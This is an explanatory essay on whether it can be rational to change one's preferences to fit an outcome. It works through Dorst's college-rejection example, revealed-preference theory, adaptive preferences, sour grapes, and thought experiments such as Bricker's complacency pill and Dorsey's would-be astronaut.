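# Preference Rationalization: Can It Be Rational to Change What You Value to Fit What You Chose?

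## What preference rationalization is

Preference rationalization is coming to value an option more, or its alternatives less, because one has chosen it or ended up with it. Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT who studies rationality, gave an example from his own youth in a July 2023 online essay. He had set his heart on Pomona College for the California sun, small classes and the freedom of the West Coast. In April, Pomona and Claremont McKenna rejected him, Northwestern put him on its waiting list, and Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) accepted him. He soon noticed how well WashU suited him. His brother was there, home was only two hours away, and he could more easily buy the motorcycle he had been dreaming about. Within a few weeks he thought this was the best possible outcome and was glad Pomona had rejected him, since otherwise he might have gone to the wrong place.

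Most people can recall changing what they value to fit how things turned out, perhaps after a lost job or a failed romance. This is often seen as comforting self-deception, but Dorst argued that it is usually rational, because someone who has to live with an outcome benefits from liking it. Whether he is right depends first on what exactly changed in the person.

### Values, beliefs and reasons

The student's values may have changed, so that living near his brother now matters to him in a way it didn't in March. Or he may have changed his beliefs about the colleges, deciding that Pomona's classes were not so small after all, or that he would have been lonely there. Or he may have changed only what he says, telling his friends that he never much cared for California. A remark like "WashU was the right place for me" could express any of these. One reader of Dorst's essay noticed that "I made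 the right choice" is ambiguous. It can mean "I would have been less satisfied with the alternative", which is a factual claim that may be false.

Psychologists often group changes of value and changes of belief together. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) says that people rationalize when they have already performed an action and then concoct the beliefs or desires that would have made it rational, which they often go on to adopt. Cushman's examples include people who came to like Greece more after researchers tricked them into thinking they had picked it over Thailand for a holiday, and gamblers who thought a horse more likely to win once they had bet on it. Liking Greece more can make a trip there better for the traveler, but a gambler's confidence doesn't improve the horse's chances.

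People sometimes invent an attitude to explain what they did without actually adopting it. Cushman mentions the person who eats the last cookie and explains that it was to spare everyone else the awkwardness. False accounts of why one acted, whether given to oneself or to others, can be called "invented reasons." Some philosophers define rationalization more narrowly. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* requires the person to accept the justification at least weakly and temporarily, which excludes deliberate lies. The cookie-eater's account is false whether he is lying or has come to believe it, but he is mistaken about himself only if he believes it.

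### How the term arose

"Rationalization" was a pejorative term long before Dorst used it. *When Rituals Fail* recounts that early psychoanalysts applied it to an unconscious defence in which a person finds a respectable reason for conduct that really springs from an unacceptable impulse. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance later gave psychologists a more general account, in which people find it unpleasant when their attitudes and actions conflict, and revise their attitudes to relieve the discomfort. The word is still pejorative in everyday speech, where calling a reason "just a rationalization" means that it was not the real one.

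A reader raised this problem in the comments on Dorst's essay. The reader granted that changes like the student's often serve people well and involve at most a minor error, but said that critics of rationalization mainly have something else in mind. Suppose Alice makes a decision that suits her and disregards Bob, then says she thought he would have wanted it. Her excuse may well serve her interests, but it misleads Bob and leaves him less able to predict what she will do next. The reader proposed calling the cases Dorst was defending "preference rationalization".

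Dorst agreed that some things people call rationalization are not rational, and said he should restrict his claim to the class the reader had picked out. But he maintained that conduct can be rational without being moral, so some of the cases people dislike might still be rational. The reader answered with another kind of case, in which people invent fake reasons for their own beliefs. This might also be useful to them, but it would still be a serious fault in their thinking.

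With this concession, Dorst leaves out much of what people ordinarily call rationalization. Alice's preferences need not have changed, since she wanted her own way before the decision and was pleased to get it. A defence of the student's new fondness for WashU therefore doesn't cover her. Which other cases it leaves out is a separate question.

### Two senses of rationality, and fundamental preference

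Both parties to this exchange relied on the standard philosophical distinction between practical and epistemic rationality. Practical rationality means acting, or managing one's attitudes, to get what one values. Epistemic rationality means forming beliefs in a way that tracks the evidence and the truth. The two can conflict because a false belief is sometimes useful. For example, Alice may sleep better if she comes to believe her own excuse, but she may also understand herself less well.

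The practical question is whether the student is better off for having come to prefer WashU. The epistemic question is whether he had to deceive himself to do so, which depends on what he means when he calls WashU the better college. If he is reporting how much he wants to go there, he may have told the truth both in March, when he preferred Pomona, and in May. If he is making a claim about which college would in fact have suited him best, and he has changed his mind without learning anything that bears on it, he looks like a wishful thinker.

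A person can also change a preference without changing any underlying value. Someone choosing between two lottery tickets might have no preference until she learns that the one on the left has the winning number. She now prefers that ticket, but only because she wanted to win all along. Philosophers call this a *derived preference*. A *fundamental preference* is between fully described outcomes, and new information about those outcomes would not change it. Someone who prefers the smell of old books to that of an expensive perfume usually can't give any further reason for the preference, and doesn't need one.

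The student's reasons for liking WashU seem to be of both kinds. He already wanted a motorcycle, so when he noticed that WashU made one easier to buy, he was working out what followed from that desire. If he also began to care more about being near his brother, that was a change in fundamental preference. The second kind of change is the harder problem, because nothing he learned about the colleges explains it.

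One complication for the definition is that news can change a fundamental preference, provided it does so other than by informing the person about the outcomes. For example, a sociable man may lose his taste for parties after receiving a letter announcing a death, even though the letter contained no information about parties.

The other, more serious complication is that some economists have doubted that fundamental preferences change at all. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that one can explain apparent changes of taste by finding a stable want underneath. On this view, people who stopped wearing padded shoulders when fashions changed had wanted social distinction all along, and different clothes came to provide it. The college case can be explained in a similar way. If "WashU, gladly" and "WashU, grudgingly" count as separate outcomes, the student may have preferred the first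 to the second from the start, and only his expectation about which he would get changed. Dorst mentions this explanation himself, using a toaster as his example. But a theorist who may always split an outcome in two can preserve fixed preferences whatever people do, and must then credit them with preferences over a very large number of finely divided possibilities. The dispute about whether the student changed is therefore partly about how much a "full" description includes.

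### What economists mean by "rationalize"

To economists, rationalizing a set of choices means representing them as the maximization of some preference ordering, with no implication of making excuses. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) credits Marcel Richter with the first general characterization, in 1966, of the choices that can be rationalized this way.

Suppose an observer records, on each occasion *t*, the menu B(t) a person chooses from and the set A(t) of options the person chooses. In *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026), a preference ordering exactly rationalizes this record if, on every occasion, A(t) consists of exactly the best options in B(t) according to that ordering. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) sets out a version for shopping that includes prices. A utility function *u*, which assigns a number to each bundle of goods, rationalizes a shopper's purchases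 if every bundle bought has the highest *u* among those the shopper could afford.

Some records defeat every such function, apart from degenerate ones that rate all bundles alike. Suppose a shopper buys A when B would have cost less, buys B when C would have cost less, and buys C when A would have cost less. If more spending could always have bought something better, then *u* would have to satisfy

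u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

which is impossible. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference forbids cycles of this kind: each bundle in the cycle is bought when the next is affordable, and at least one of the bundles passed over is strictly cheaper. A theorem of Sydney Afriat's shows that, for a finite record of purchases at positive prices, the absence of such cycles is also enough. Some utility function will then fit, and it will be one under which a slightly different bundle is always better. Without this last requirement the theorem would be empty, because a shopper indifferent among all bundles could have bought anything.

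The economist does the rationalizing, and the shopper doesn't need to know about it. An ordering that fits someone's choices doesn't reveal their reasons, and may be only a convenient summary of what they chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* classes preferences as states of mind and choices as actions, and calls the attempt to reduce one to the other rightly suspect.

This method has trouble with changes of taste. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives the example of a person who prefers rock music at one time and electronic music later. A model that infers one fixed ordering from both periods fails, although the obvious explanation is that the person's taste changed. An economist can make an ordering fit by dating the options, so that rock at twenty and rock at thirty count as different goods, but with enough dates an ordering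 will fit almost any sequence of choices.

These different senses raise two questions about the student. The first is whether the change was good for him and made without error. The second is whether one can describe him as a single coherent agent from the day he applied to Pomona to the day he was glad not to be going. The answers may differ. A person might benefit from a change that no fixed ranking of colleges can represent, and a gambler who is wrong about every horse might still bet with perfect consistency.

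### Chosen and imposed outcomes

The college example is odd in one respect for a theory about choice, because the student never chose WashU over Pomona; Pomona rejected him. His new attitude is an *adaptive preference*, one that a person forms in response to which options are available. Preferences can also adapt to an option that the person picked freely, and the evidence leaves some doubt about whether the two processes are alike.

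Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), who ran the Greece and Thailand experiment, thought that choosing mattered. *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* reports that people rated a destination more highly after they believed they had picked it, but not after a computer had openly picked it for them. On that evidence, the student should not have grown much fonder of WashU. But people also come to like things they never chose. Those given an object at random ask more for it than others will pay, which *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites as a preference shift without choice. *Inaugurating Rationalization*, by Kristin Laurin of the University of British Columbia, reports three field studies of imposed changes. In two of them, San Franciscans thought better of a ban on plastic water bottles just after it took effect than just before, and Americans thought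 better of Donald Trump's presidency once he took office.

Laurin's remaining study, of smokers in Ontario, shows how easily changes of value can be confused with changes of belief. The smokers reported twice what share of their smoking they did in various places. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, those who answered again after a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios reported doing a smaller share of their past smoking in those places than they had at first. Those who answered again just before the ban showed no such shift. The smokers who answered after the ban seem to have conveniently revised their memories, whereas the San Franciscans may simply have begun to mind the bottle ban less.

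One can reconcile these findings with the null result for computer picks. Laurin's earlier work suggested that people rationalize what they feel stuck with. The student faced four real years in St. Louis, but the trips in the holiday experiment were imaginary, so nobody was stuck with one. The computer-pick groups were also small, with 19 and 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

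Even if choice and imposition produce the same feelings, they may differ in what they justify. A person's own choice may be evidence of what they already valued, whereas a rejection from Pomona is evidence only of what Pomona wanted. Choice also matters for coherence. Someone who picks WashU over Pomona in April but would pick Pomona over WashU in May has preferences that seem inconsistent, whereas the rejected student didn't have both options in April. And someone who still has a choice to make can foresee the change in their preferences and take it into account, which raises the problem of whether to decide by present or future preferences.

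Philosophical arguments can show whether a change like the student's would be rational if it occurred, given some view of what is good for him. A formal model can show how such a change would appear in behaviour. For example, *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) shows that preferences which respond to past choices can generate patterns of behaviour that independently drifting preferences cannot. Experiments are needed to find out whether anyone's preferences do respond in that way. Experimenters have to make sure that a choice changed a preference and did not merely reveal one that they had measured badly, and much of *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* is about this problem. Even an experiment that solved it would not show whether the change was rational.

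## The argument that changing your preferences maximizes expected value

Dorst first observes that how good an outcome is for someone depends on both what they get and how they feel about it. Four years at WashU will go better for a student who is glad to be there than for one who wishes he were in California. Once the letters have arrived, the student can't do much about which college he attends, but he may still have some control over how he feels about it. If he can come to like WashU more without giving up much, he will be better off. Dorst thinks it would be irrational not to, because the student would be "leaving happiness on the table".

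The argument judges options by their expected value, which is the average value of an option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, give the example of someone deciding whether to apply to a university that has a 40% chance of accepting her. If getting in is worth 20 to her and a wasted application is worth −10, the expected value of applying is

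0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2,

which is better than the 0 she would get by not applying. Calculations like this usually take the 20 and the −10 as given. Dorst's point is that people can partly change these numbers too. If she learned to mind rejection less, so that a wasted application was worth −5, the expected value of applying would rise from 2 to 5.

### The musical

In Dorst's example, a friend wanted to see a musical that didn't much interest Dorst. He enjoys musicals more if he has heard the soundtrack beforehand, because he can follow along, but he wouldn't enjoy listening to this soundtrack for its own sake. So he had to decide both whether to go and whether to listen. Suppose that staying home is worth 4 to him and the musical is worth 3, and that listening subtracts 1 either way but adds 3 to the value of the performance if he goes.

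| | Don't listen | Listen first |
|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Go to the musical | 3 | 3 − 1 + 3 = 5 |

The best plan is to listen and then go, which is worth 5. Listening helps only if he goes, because it raises the value of going from 3 to 5 but lowers the value of staying home from 4 to 3.

For someone who is definitely going, listening pays whenever the added enjoyment, *e*, is greater than the cost of listening, *l*. Whether he should go at all is a separate matter. If staying home is worth *n* and the musical *m*, then going and listening beats a quiet evening at home only if

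m − l + e > n.

If the soundtrack added only 1.5, for example, listening would still be worthwhile for someone who had promised to go, since it would raise the value of his evening from 3 to 3.5. But without the promise, he would do better to stay home. The student is like the person who promised, because he is going to WashU however he feels about it.

However, the two cases differ in another way. Before listening to the soundtrack, Dorst would rather stay home than go, by 4 to 3. Afterwards he would rather go, by 5 to 3. He wanted an enjoyable evening all along, and the soundtrack only changed which evening would be more enjoyable, so his new preference for going is only a derived one. Dorst acknowledges in a footnote that the table shows no actual change in what he values.

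The student may have a new fundamental preference for living near his brother, which doesn't follow from his earlier preferences in this way. The argument can still apply to him if he already wants to be happy, because he has a reason to *acquire* any preference that would make him happier. But this is a reason to change himself, and it may not be a reason to prefer WashU.

### What the argument assumes

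The argument assumes that the student can change how he feels. Few people can come to like something by deciding to. *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons* describes a similar difficulty with belief. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because of the expected rewards. Someone who accepts his argument will still find it hard to believe for that reason, but can encourage belief indirectly by taking the Eucharist more often and spending less time discussing theology with atheist friends. Listening to a soundtrack is a similarly indirect method. The student might visit his brother, or go and look at motorcycles.

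Such methods sometimes fail. If listening has a probability *p* of making the musical more enjoyable, it is worth 3*p* − 1 on average to someone who is going, so he should listen only if *p* is above one third. If the soundtrack is sure to work but the outing might not happen, the probability of the outing must be above one third instead. It can therefore make sense to prepare to like an outcome that isn't certain, if it is likely enough.

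It matters more that the person can't change the outcome, because discontent can be useful to someone who still can. Suppose WashU is worth 4 to the student if he stays discontented and 6 if he comes to like it, while Pomona would be worth 9. Suppose also that he would apply to transfer only if he were discontented, and would get in with probability *q*. Staying discontented is then worth 4 + 5*q* on average, which is more than 6 if *q* is above 0.4. Pomona had just turned him down, so his chances were probably worse than that. But someone in a bad job with other offers might do better to keep disliking it for a while.

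The gain from the change also has to outweigh its downsides. Listening to a soundtrack means an hour or so of mild boredom. The downsides of changing what one cares about are harder to assess, because preferences also affect later choices. A student who learns to prize living near his family may one day turn down a good job in California. This would be a real loss by his old preferences, but possibly not by his new ones.

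Dorst judges an outcome by the attitudes the person will have when it happens. This seems right for a musical, since the point of going is mostly to enjoy it. It is less plausible when someone wants something other than enjoyment. A novelist who wants to write a good book doesn't get what she wants by becoming pleased with a bad one. If only later attitudes count, it also seems that people could do best by changing all their desires so that anything would satisfy them.

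One could instead give some weight to the person's present attitudes. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, develop an economic theory in which people adopt the worldviews by which they judge their experiences. When they evaluate a future outcome, they give some weight to the worldview they have now and some to the one they expect to have. Suppose the student rates WashU at 4 by his present outlook and would rate it at 6 by another that he could adopt. If λ is the weight on his present outlook, the formula that Bernheim and colleagues use would put the value of going to WashU with the new outlook at

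(1 − λ) × 6 + λ × 4 = 6 − 2λ.

Adopting it therefore gains him 2 − 2λ, before subtracting any drawbacks of the change. Dorst's argument in effect sets λ to 0, so the student gains 2. If λ is 1, he gains nothing, and even a small drawback would leave him worse off. Dorst could reply that the student already wants to be happy, so even by his present outlook, going to WashU gladly is worth more than 4. This is probably true of most people, but the argument then depends on how much they care about being happy compared with the other things they want.

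### Whether desirability is an objective fact

Economists worry that traders could exploit someone whose preferences shift in this way. Dorst expects philosophers to object instead that there are objective facts about how desirable each option is for a given person at a given time. If so, the student who rates WashU higher in May than in March is a wishful thinker, however happy the change makes him.

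Dorst grants that this probably happens in some cases. One of his replies, which he takes from Cushman, is that people can learn from their choices things they already knew unconsciously. His other reply is that a fact can be objective and still be partly under someone's control. There is a fact about how much he will enjoy the musical, and he can change it by listening to the soundtrack. If he then expects to enjoy the evening more, he is right, even if he learned nothing from his choice. Dorst adds that a person's mindset can even affect their hormone levels and blood pressure, which contribute to how good an experience is for them.

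Whether this reply works depends on what people mean when they rate things. In the 1956 experiment that Dorst relies on, people rated household appliances for desirability on a scale from 1 to 8, chose between two of them, and then rated them again. Suppose someone chose a toaster and raised her rating of it from 5 to 6. There are several things she could have meant:

- She may have been reporting how much she wanted the toaster at the time. Both ratings can then be accurate, like the student's reports in March and May of where he wanted to go.
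- She may have been predicting how much she would enjoy owning it. A good prediction would have allowed for her coming to like the toaster once it was hers, so if the rise was predictable, her first rating was too low. She did make a mistake, but she made it before she chose.
- She may have been judging how good a toaster it was. In that case Dorst's reply fails, because resolving to eat more toast won't make the machine brown it more evenly.

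So the reply works if people are rating how much they want something now, or how much they would enjoy it given their present attitude to it, but not if they are rating qualities that their attitudes can't affect.

The argument is also less convincing about the item she rejected. People tend to lower their ratings of that too, but disliking the coffee-maker doesn't make her enjoy her toast more. It might spare her some regret, and if she says she wants the coffee-maker less than she did, that may well be true. But Dorst's own account gives her reason to doubt that she would have been unhappy with it, since she would probably have come to like it if she had taken it home. The same goes for the student's relief at not going to Pomona. If Pomona had accepted him, he might have spent May thankful that he wasn't going to WashU.

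*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) makes a related objection about the weight people give to their reasons. Suppose a car buyer with a long commute cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior, then finds that the efficient car is unavailable. Her commute hasn't changed, so she has no reason to decide that fuel efficiency matters less. She can take the car's unavailability into account in deciding to buy the elegant one, but she can't reasonably treat it as a reason to rank elegance above efficiency.

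This seems right about a buyer who talks herself into thinking that fuel costs don't matter, because she will still have to pay them. But she can learn to enjoy the interior more without changing her mind about fuel, and the student can come to love living near his brother while still thinking that small classes are good. Dorst's argument therefore gives people a much stronger reason to care more about what they have than to care less about what they missed.

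### Changes that simply happen

Dorst's argument is about what people should do with the control they have over their preferences. If they exercised none, they may have been lucky rather than rational. Dorst could decide to listen to his soundtrack, but the student doesn't seem to have planned his change of heart, which came "like clockwork". The people in the holiday experiment who wrongly believed they had picked Greece didn't set out to like it more either. Dorst also calls rationalization a "psychological immune system", but people don't think of running a fever as a rational decision, even though an immune system usually does them good.

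Philosophers often discuss this problem using Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Jon Elster, who made "adaptive preference" a standard term, distinguished the fox's unconscious change from "character planning", in which people deliberately shape their own desires. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (Colburn, 2011) argues that the fox's kind of change undermines autonomy because it involves covert influence, meaning that the preference has an explanation the agent is necessarily unaware of, so the agent hasn't decided on it. The student may be better off than the fox, since he could admit that he likes WashU partly because he ended up there and go on liking it.

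People don't have to control every step of the change for it to count as character planning. Colburn mentions someone who fails to change her preferences openly, so she turns to a master of covert persuasion. She won't notice how the change comes about, but she has decided to undergo it. But *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* argues that people's autonomy can be compromised even when they induced the preference in themselves.

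We can also assess whether an attitude is rational when nobody chose it. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain can't help believing that it is raining, and her belief is rational because she has good evidence for it. To assess involuntary preferences in the same way, we need a standard for them. *Desire's Own Reasons* proposes that a desire is correct when satisfying it would also be satisfactory to the person who has it. Desires naturally respond to such reasons through experience and imagination. So if the student pictures weekends with his brother and comes to want to go to WashU, his desire can be correct even though he didn't choose it. Wanting to be there may also help make it satisfying, whereas believing in God doesn't help make God exist.

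A critic might still say that the benefits of liking WashU are the wrong kind of reason for liking it. *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons* illustrates this problem with the toxin puzzle, in which someone offers you a reward for *intending* to do something that will have a bad result. You get the reward whether or not you act on the intention, and it doesn't seem to make the intention rational. If a rich uncle paid the student to like WashU, the money would be a reason of this sort. But the enjoyment he gets from liking WashU is enjoyment of the place itself, so it is harder to separate from WashU's merits. The paper also argues that some reasons for having or not having an attitude are of the right kind even though they aren't about the attitude's object. For example, if you expect to learn more before you have to decide whether to drive to Los Angeles, you have a good reason not to form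 an intention either way yet, but this isn't a reason for or against the drive.

We can also assess a change by looking at the preferences that result from it. *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) argues that character planning leaves the agent with a coherent preference structure, whereas sour grapes doesn't. As Colburn summarizes the view, the fox changes his mind about particular things without reconsidering what makes things of that type desirable. The student would be like the fox if he now preferred WashU to Pomona but still ranked sunshine, small classes and distance from home above everything WashU offered. If he has come to care more about his family, and would now give it more weight in other decisions too, his preferences may be coherent. They could be coherent or incoherent even if he had no control over the change.

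The expected-value argument still applies only if he has some control over how his preferences change, but he can have that control even if he didn't start the change. Once he notices that he is growing fonder of WashU, he can encourage the feeling by looking at motorcycles, or resist it by rereading the Pomona brochure. If he is going to WashU anyway, and can encourage the feeling without deceiving himself, the argument gives him a reason to put the brochure away.

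## Changing your desires instead of satisfying them

The student is going to WashU whatever he feels, so he has a reason to put the Pomona brochure away. But if liking what one has is so valuable, it is unclear why he should have applied to Pomona and waited to be rejected, instead of learning to love the first college that would take him.

Some theories hold that people's lives go well to the extent that they have what they want. On any such theory, people can improve their lives either by getting what they want or by coming to want what they already have. The philosopher Richard Arneson raised the problem that the second then seems as good as the first. One reader of Dorst's essay made the same objection more bluntly, asking why anyone should work to get what they want when they could rewrite their utility function and be happy without doing anything else. The reader meant this to reduce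 Dorst's argument to absurdity, but admitted that people seriously recommend wanting what you have as a way to be happy.

### The complacency pill

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, developed a theory on which a prudent person gets the best life they can by the standard of their own preferences, partly by changing the world to suit their preferences and partly by changing their preferences to suit the world. Bricker doesn't argue that it is rational to be prudent in this sense, so Dorst would need a further step to use the theory.

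The theory has to deal with choices that change the preferences by which the person will judge them. Bricker imagines a would-be philosopher whose only job offer is in the Black Hills of Wyoming. He could otherwise drive a cab in New York. At present he can't stand the thought of country living, and as a cab driver he would go on feeling that way. But if he moved to Wyoming, he would soon prefer a rodeo to a symphony. Suppose the two men he might become would rate the two lives like this:

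| | Driving a cab in New York | Teaching in Wyoming |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by the cab driver | 3 | −5 |
| Rated by the Wyoming philosopher | −2 | 8 |

Each man prefers his own life to the other's, so asking whether he would be glad of his choice doesn't help. Bricker instead compares how well each life satisfies the man who lives it. The life in Wyoming scores 8 and the other scores 3, so he concludes that going to Wyoming is more prudent. If U<sub>w</sub>(v) is the value of life *v* according to the preferences the person has in life *w*, averaged over that whole life, then the most prudent life is the one with the highest U<sub>w</sub>(w). This assumes that we can measure the satisfaction of different possible selves on a common scale, which Bricker thinks is no harder than comparing one person's satisfaction at different ages.

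The same rule explains what is wrong with another of Bricker's pills, which would turn the taker into the willing slave of a wicked master. His life would be miserable, but the pill would also give him a "bias toward the actual", so he would always prefer what happened to what could have happened. If he rated his life as a slave at −5, he would rate the free life he gave up even lower. He would be glad he took the pill, but he would be worse off than if he had stayed free and rated his life at 3.

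The student shows something like this bias when he is relieved that Pomona rejected him. If he has only come to think less of Pomona, he will believe he was lucky to be rejected, but he will be no more satisfied with his life at WashU than before. So someone's conviction that things turned out for the best is poor evidence that changing their preferences did them much good.

Bricker's rule gets into trouble with a third drug, the complacency pill, which makes people completely satisfied with their circumstances from then on, come what may. Suppose someone who expects to live to 80 would rate an ordinary life at 3. Before taking the pill he finds the idea of drugged contentment abhorrent and rates a life that includes it at −2, but afterwards he rates it at 10. If he takes the pill at 60, the average over his life is

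(60 × −2 + 20 × 10) / 80 = 1,

so he should refuse it. If he takes it at 40, the average is 4, and he should accept. The rule does give some weight to his earlier disgust, but this only means that he should take the pill while he is young.

Bricker considered giving a say to all the people the agent could have become, most of whom would presumably despise the pill-taker. He rejected this because they are "a pretty shabby lot". They include someone who made every mistake the agent might have made, and nobody needs to care what they would think. He suggests instead that the contented person the pill produces might not be the person who took it. He suggests that a sharp enough break in someone's preferences is like death, so a prudent person would take the pill only if every other future were worse than not existing.

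This answer is hard to reconcile with what Bricker says about Wyoming. The philosopher's attitude to country living also changes extensively, but Bricker counts him as the same man. His change is gradual and the pill's is sudden, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference, since a complacency pill that worked slowly would hardly be more attractive. Bricker also allows that personal identity may come in degrees, which would make taking the pill partly like dying. But a pill that removed only one wish would leave the person intact, and they would still face the question of whether to take it.

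Another worry about unlimited contentment is that it gives people no reason to do one thing rather than another. In his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Richard Holton explains that if people's preferences will adapt to anything, then a utilitarian who wants to satisfy their desires will succeed whatever he does. Economists who model people as choosing their own utility functions face a similar problem, since a function that ranked all outcomes equally would justify any action. But this is more of a problem for the theorist than for the person who took the pill, because that person no longer needs to choose well.

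A second reader of Dorst's essay suspected that some people dislike rationalization because they don't want to be someone whose preferences the world can reshape. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus took nearly the opposite view, warning that whoever can give or withhold what you want is your master (quoted in Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*). Epictetus seems right that someone who wants very little is hard to bribe or threaten. But the people Dorst's reader described also seem to have a point, because it is easy to neglect someone who will come to like whatever they get. In any case, people who don't want to be endlessly adaptable already have a preference against taking the complacency pill, and that preference counts for something on any theory that gives weight to present preferences as well as future ones.

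### Faith and the astronaut's job

The philosopher Dale Dorsey discusses a less drastic pill. Faith is a pilot who wants to be an astronaut. She can become one, or she can take a pill that removes the wish. Suppose being an astronaut is worth 9 to her, the burden of training subtracts 2, and being a pilot will be worth 8 once the wish is gone. Becoming an astronaut is then worth 7 overall, and taking the pill is worth 8. Most people would still advise her to become an astronaut, and they can't object that the pill would kill her, since she would lose only one wish.

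Dorsey distinguishes two views of what is good for people when they get what they want. On a *state-based* view, the good thing is the combined state of preferring something and having it. The pill produces such a state just as the new job would, because Faith will want to be a pilot and will be one. On an *object-based* view, the good thing is the object she prefers, here being an astronaut, and her preference makes it good for her. The pill only stops her from caring about being an astronaut, without bringing her any closer to becoming one.

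The object-based view alone doesn't explain why Faith should refuse the pill. If she took it, she would value being a pilot, so being a pilot would then be good for her, perhaps almost as good as being an astronaut would have been. The explanation also requires a view about which preferences give her *prudential reasons*, or reasons of self-interest. Perhaps these reasons come only from what she values now. She now values being an astronaut, and she would value the life the pill offers only after taking it.

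But that makes it hard to explain why a twenty-year-old should save for the comforts she will want at seventy. One could fix this by counting future preferences that a person will have whatever she does, while ignoring those that her choice would create. That would support saving for a pension but not taking the pill. But many good choices create the preferences that make them good. A child who doesn't care about music may have a reason to start piano lessons because of how much she will come to love playing, even though she would never miss it otherwise. The amended view also rules out counting how much the philosopher would enjoy Wyoming. And it gives the student no direct reason to become fond of WashU, although he may have an indirect one if he already wants to be happy.

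### After the post has closed

Preference rationalization begins only when the alternative has gone, which changes Faith's case. Suppose she has failed the last medical test and will never go into space. She can remain a pilot who wishes she were an astronaut, which is worth 4 to her, or take the pill and have a life worth 8. The state-based view favours the pill. The object-based view no longer gives her a reason to refuse it, because refusing won't make her an astronaut, and being a pilot will be better for her if she values it. Arneson's problem was that changing one's desires seemed as good as satisfying them, but this doesn't count against Faith's taking the pill, because she can't satisfy her desire to be an astronaut.

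She might still think she should respect her old wish. Bricker distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that are not. Someone who orders a huge dinner may look forward to dessert, but he doesn't want the waiter to bring it if he is too full to want it by then. In contrast, Bricker describes a man who has spent his life trying to write a masterpiece that will make him famous after his death. He finishes it, falls fatally ill, and finds at the last moment that he no longer cares about fame. If asked in his youth whether to let this later self decide about publishing, he would probably have said "definitely not!" Bricker thinks a prudent man would take this into account.

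If Faith's wish was like the writer's, her failure to reach space still matters to how well her life has gone, even after she loses the wish. But the writer can still send off his manuscript, while Faith will stay on the ground whether or not she takes the pill. Her old wish therefore can't count against the pill, unless she also wanted to keep that wish. A widower, for example, may want to keep missing his wife even though she can't come back, because he would feel that stopping betrayed her. The student presumably felt no such loyalty to Pomona.

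Arneson's problem returns if people can foresee that they will adapt. Go back to the time before Faith trained for the test, and suppose that she has an even chance of passing. If she would stay discontented after failing, then trying is worth

0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 4.5,

which is slightly better than the 4 she gets by remaining a discontented pilot. If she can take the pill after failing, trying is worth

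0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 6.5,

but taking the pill straight away is worth 8. Being able to make the best of failure has given her a reason not to try.

She can avoid this result by judging the contented pilot's life partly by her present preferences. If *x* is how she rates that life now, then it is better to try first and take the pill only if she fails whenever

0.5 × 9 + 0.5*x* − 2 > *x*,

which is true if *x* is less than 5. So it can make sense for her to adapt to failure without giving up in advance. But Dorst judges outcomes by the attitudes people will have when they happen, and on that basis *x* is 8. His argument works for a student who has already received his rejection letters. It needs some weight on present preferences if it is not also to advise next year's applicants to aim lower.

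### Sour grapes and character planning

Aesop's fox also wants something he can't have, but he seems to adapt badly, because he decides the grapes are sour when they aren't. Holton points out that the fox could have stopped wanting the grapes, or even come to want not to eat them, without making a mistake. Elster would still object if a blind drive had caused this change without the fox's awareness. Elster's models of character planning are Stoics and Buddhists, who want to have desires that fit the world.

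Elster had doubts about character planning too. He admitted that in an earlier book he had been too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their characters, and he saw "hubris" in thinking one can be the master of one's soul. People who try to be spontaneous tend to fail, and insomniacs who try to fall asleep make things worse. If contentment is similar, most people who achieve it will do it without a plan, and Elster's contrast would count against most of the changes Dorst defends.

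But the lack of a plan may not be the problem. Colburn observes that people don't usually decide to become hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks these desires threaten their autonomy. Elster also suggests that in character planning, a person's *meta-preferences* (preferences about what to prefer) shape the change. Colburn replies with an example from Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. If she suppresses her reluctance, she follows a meta-preference but seems less autonomous as a result.

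Luc Bovens's diagnosis in *Sour grapes and character planning*, that the fox's new preferences don't cohere, doesn't cover every case either. David Zimmerman replied that it leaves out more thorough foxes. A fox who persuades himself that all vermilion grapes are sour may have coherent preferences, because he has revised his view of the whole type, but he is still deceiving himself.

Breakey thinks critics of adaptive preferences have treated several different processes as one. He defends one he calls "Hellenistic adaptation", after the Stoics and Epicureans, in which people stop wanting something because wanting it was not making them happy. A desire they can't satisfy exposes them to disappointment and worry, and takes time and effort from desires they could satisfy. They needn't plan the change carefully. Someone who burns an old lover's photographs, or tells himself to get over her, is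 already trying to change what he wants. Breakey reserves "sour grapes" for people who come to believe that the thing wouldn't be desirable for anyone. He also describes people who work up a dislike of what they can't have, and keep rehearsing its defects, but still want it underneath. If it became available, they would soon admit that they had wanted it all along.

This suggests a test for the student. Suppose Pomona called in June to offer him a place after all. If he forgot his complaints about Pomona at once, they were probably hiding his disappointment. But accepting the place wouldn't show that he had only pretended to like WashU. If he now rated WashU at 6 and still rated Pomona at 9, he could sincerely like WashU and still choose Pomona.

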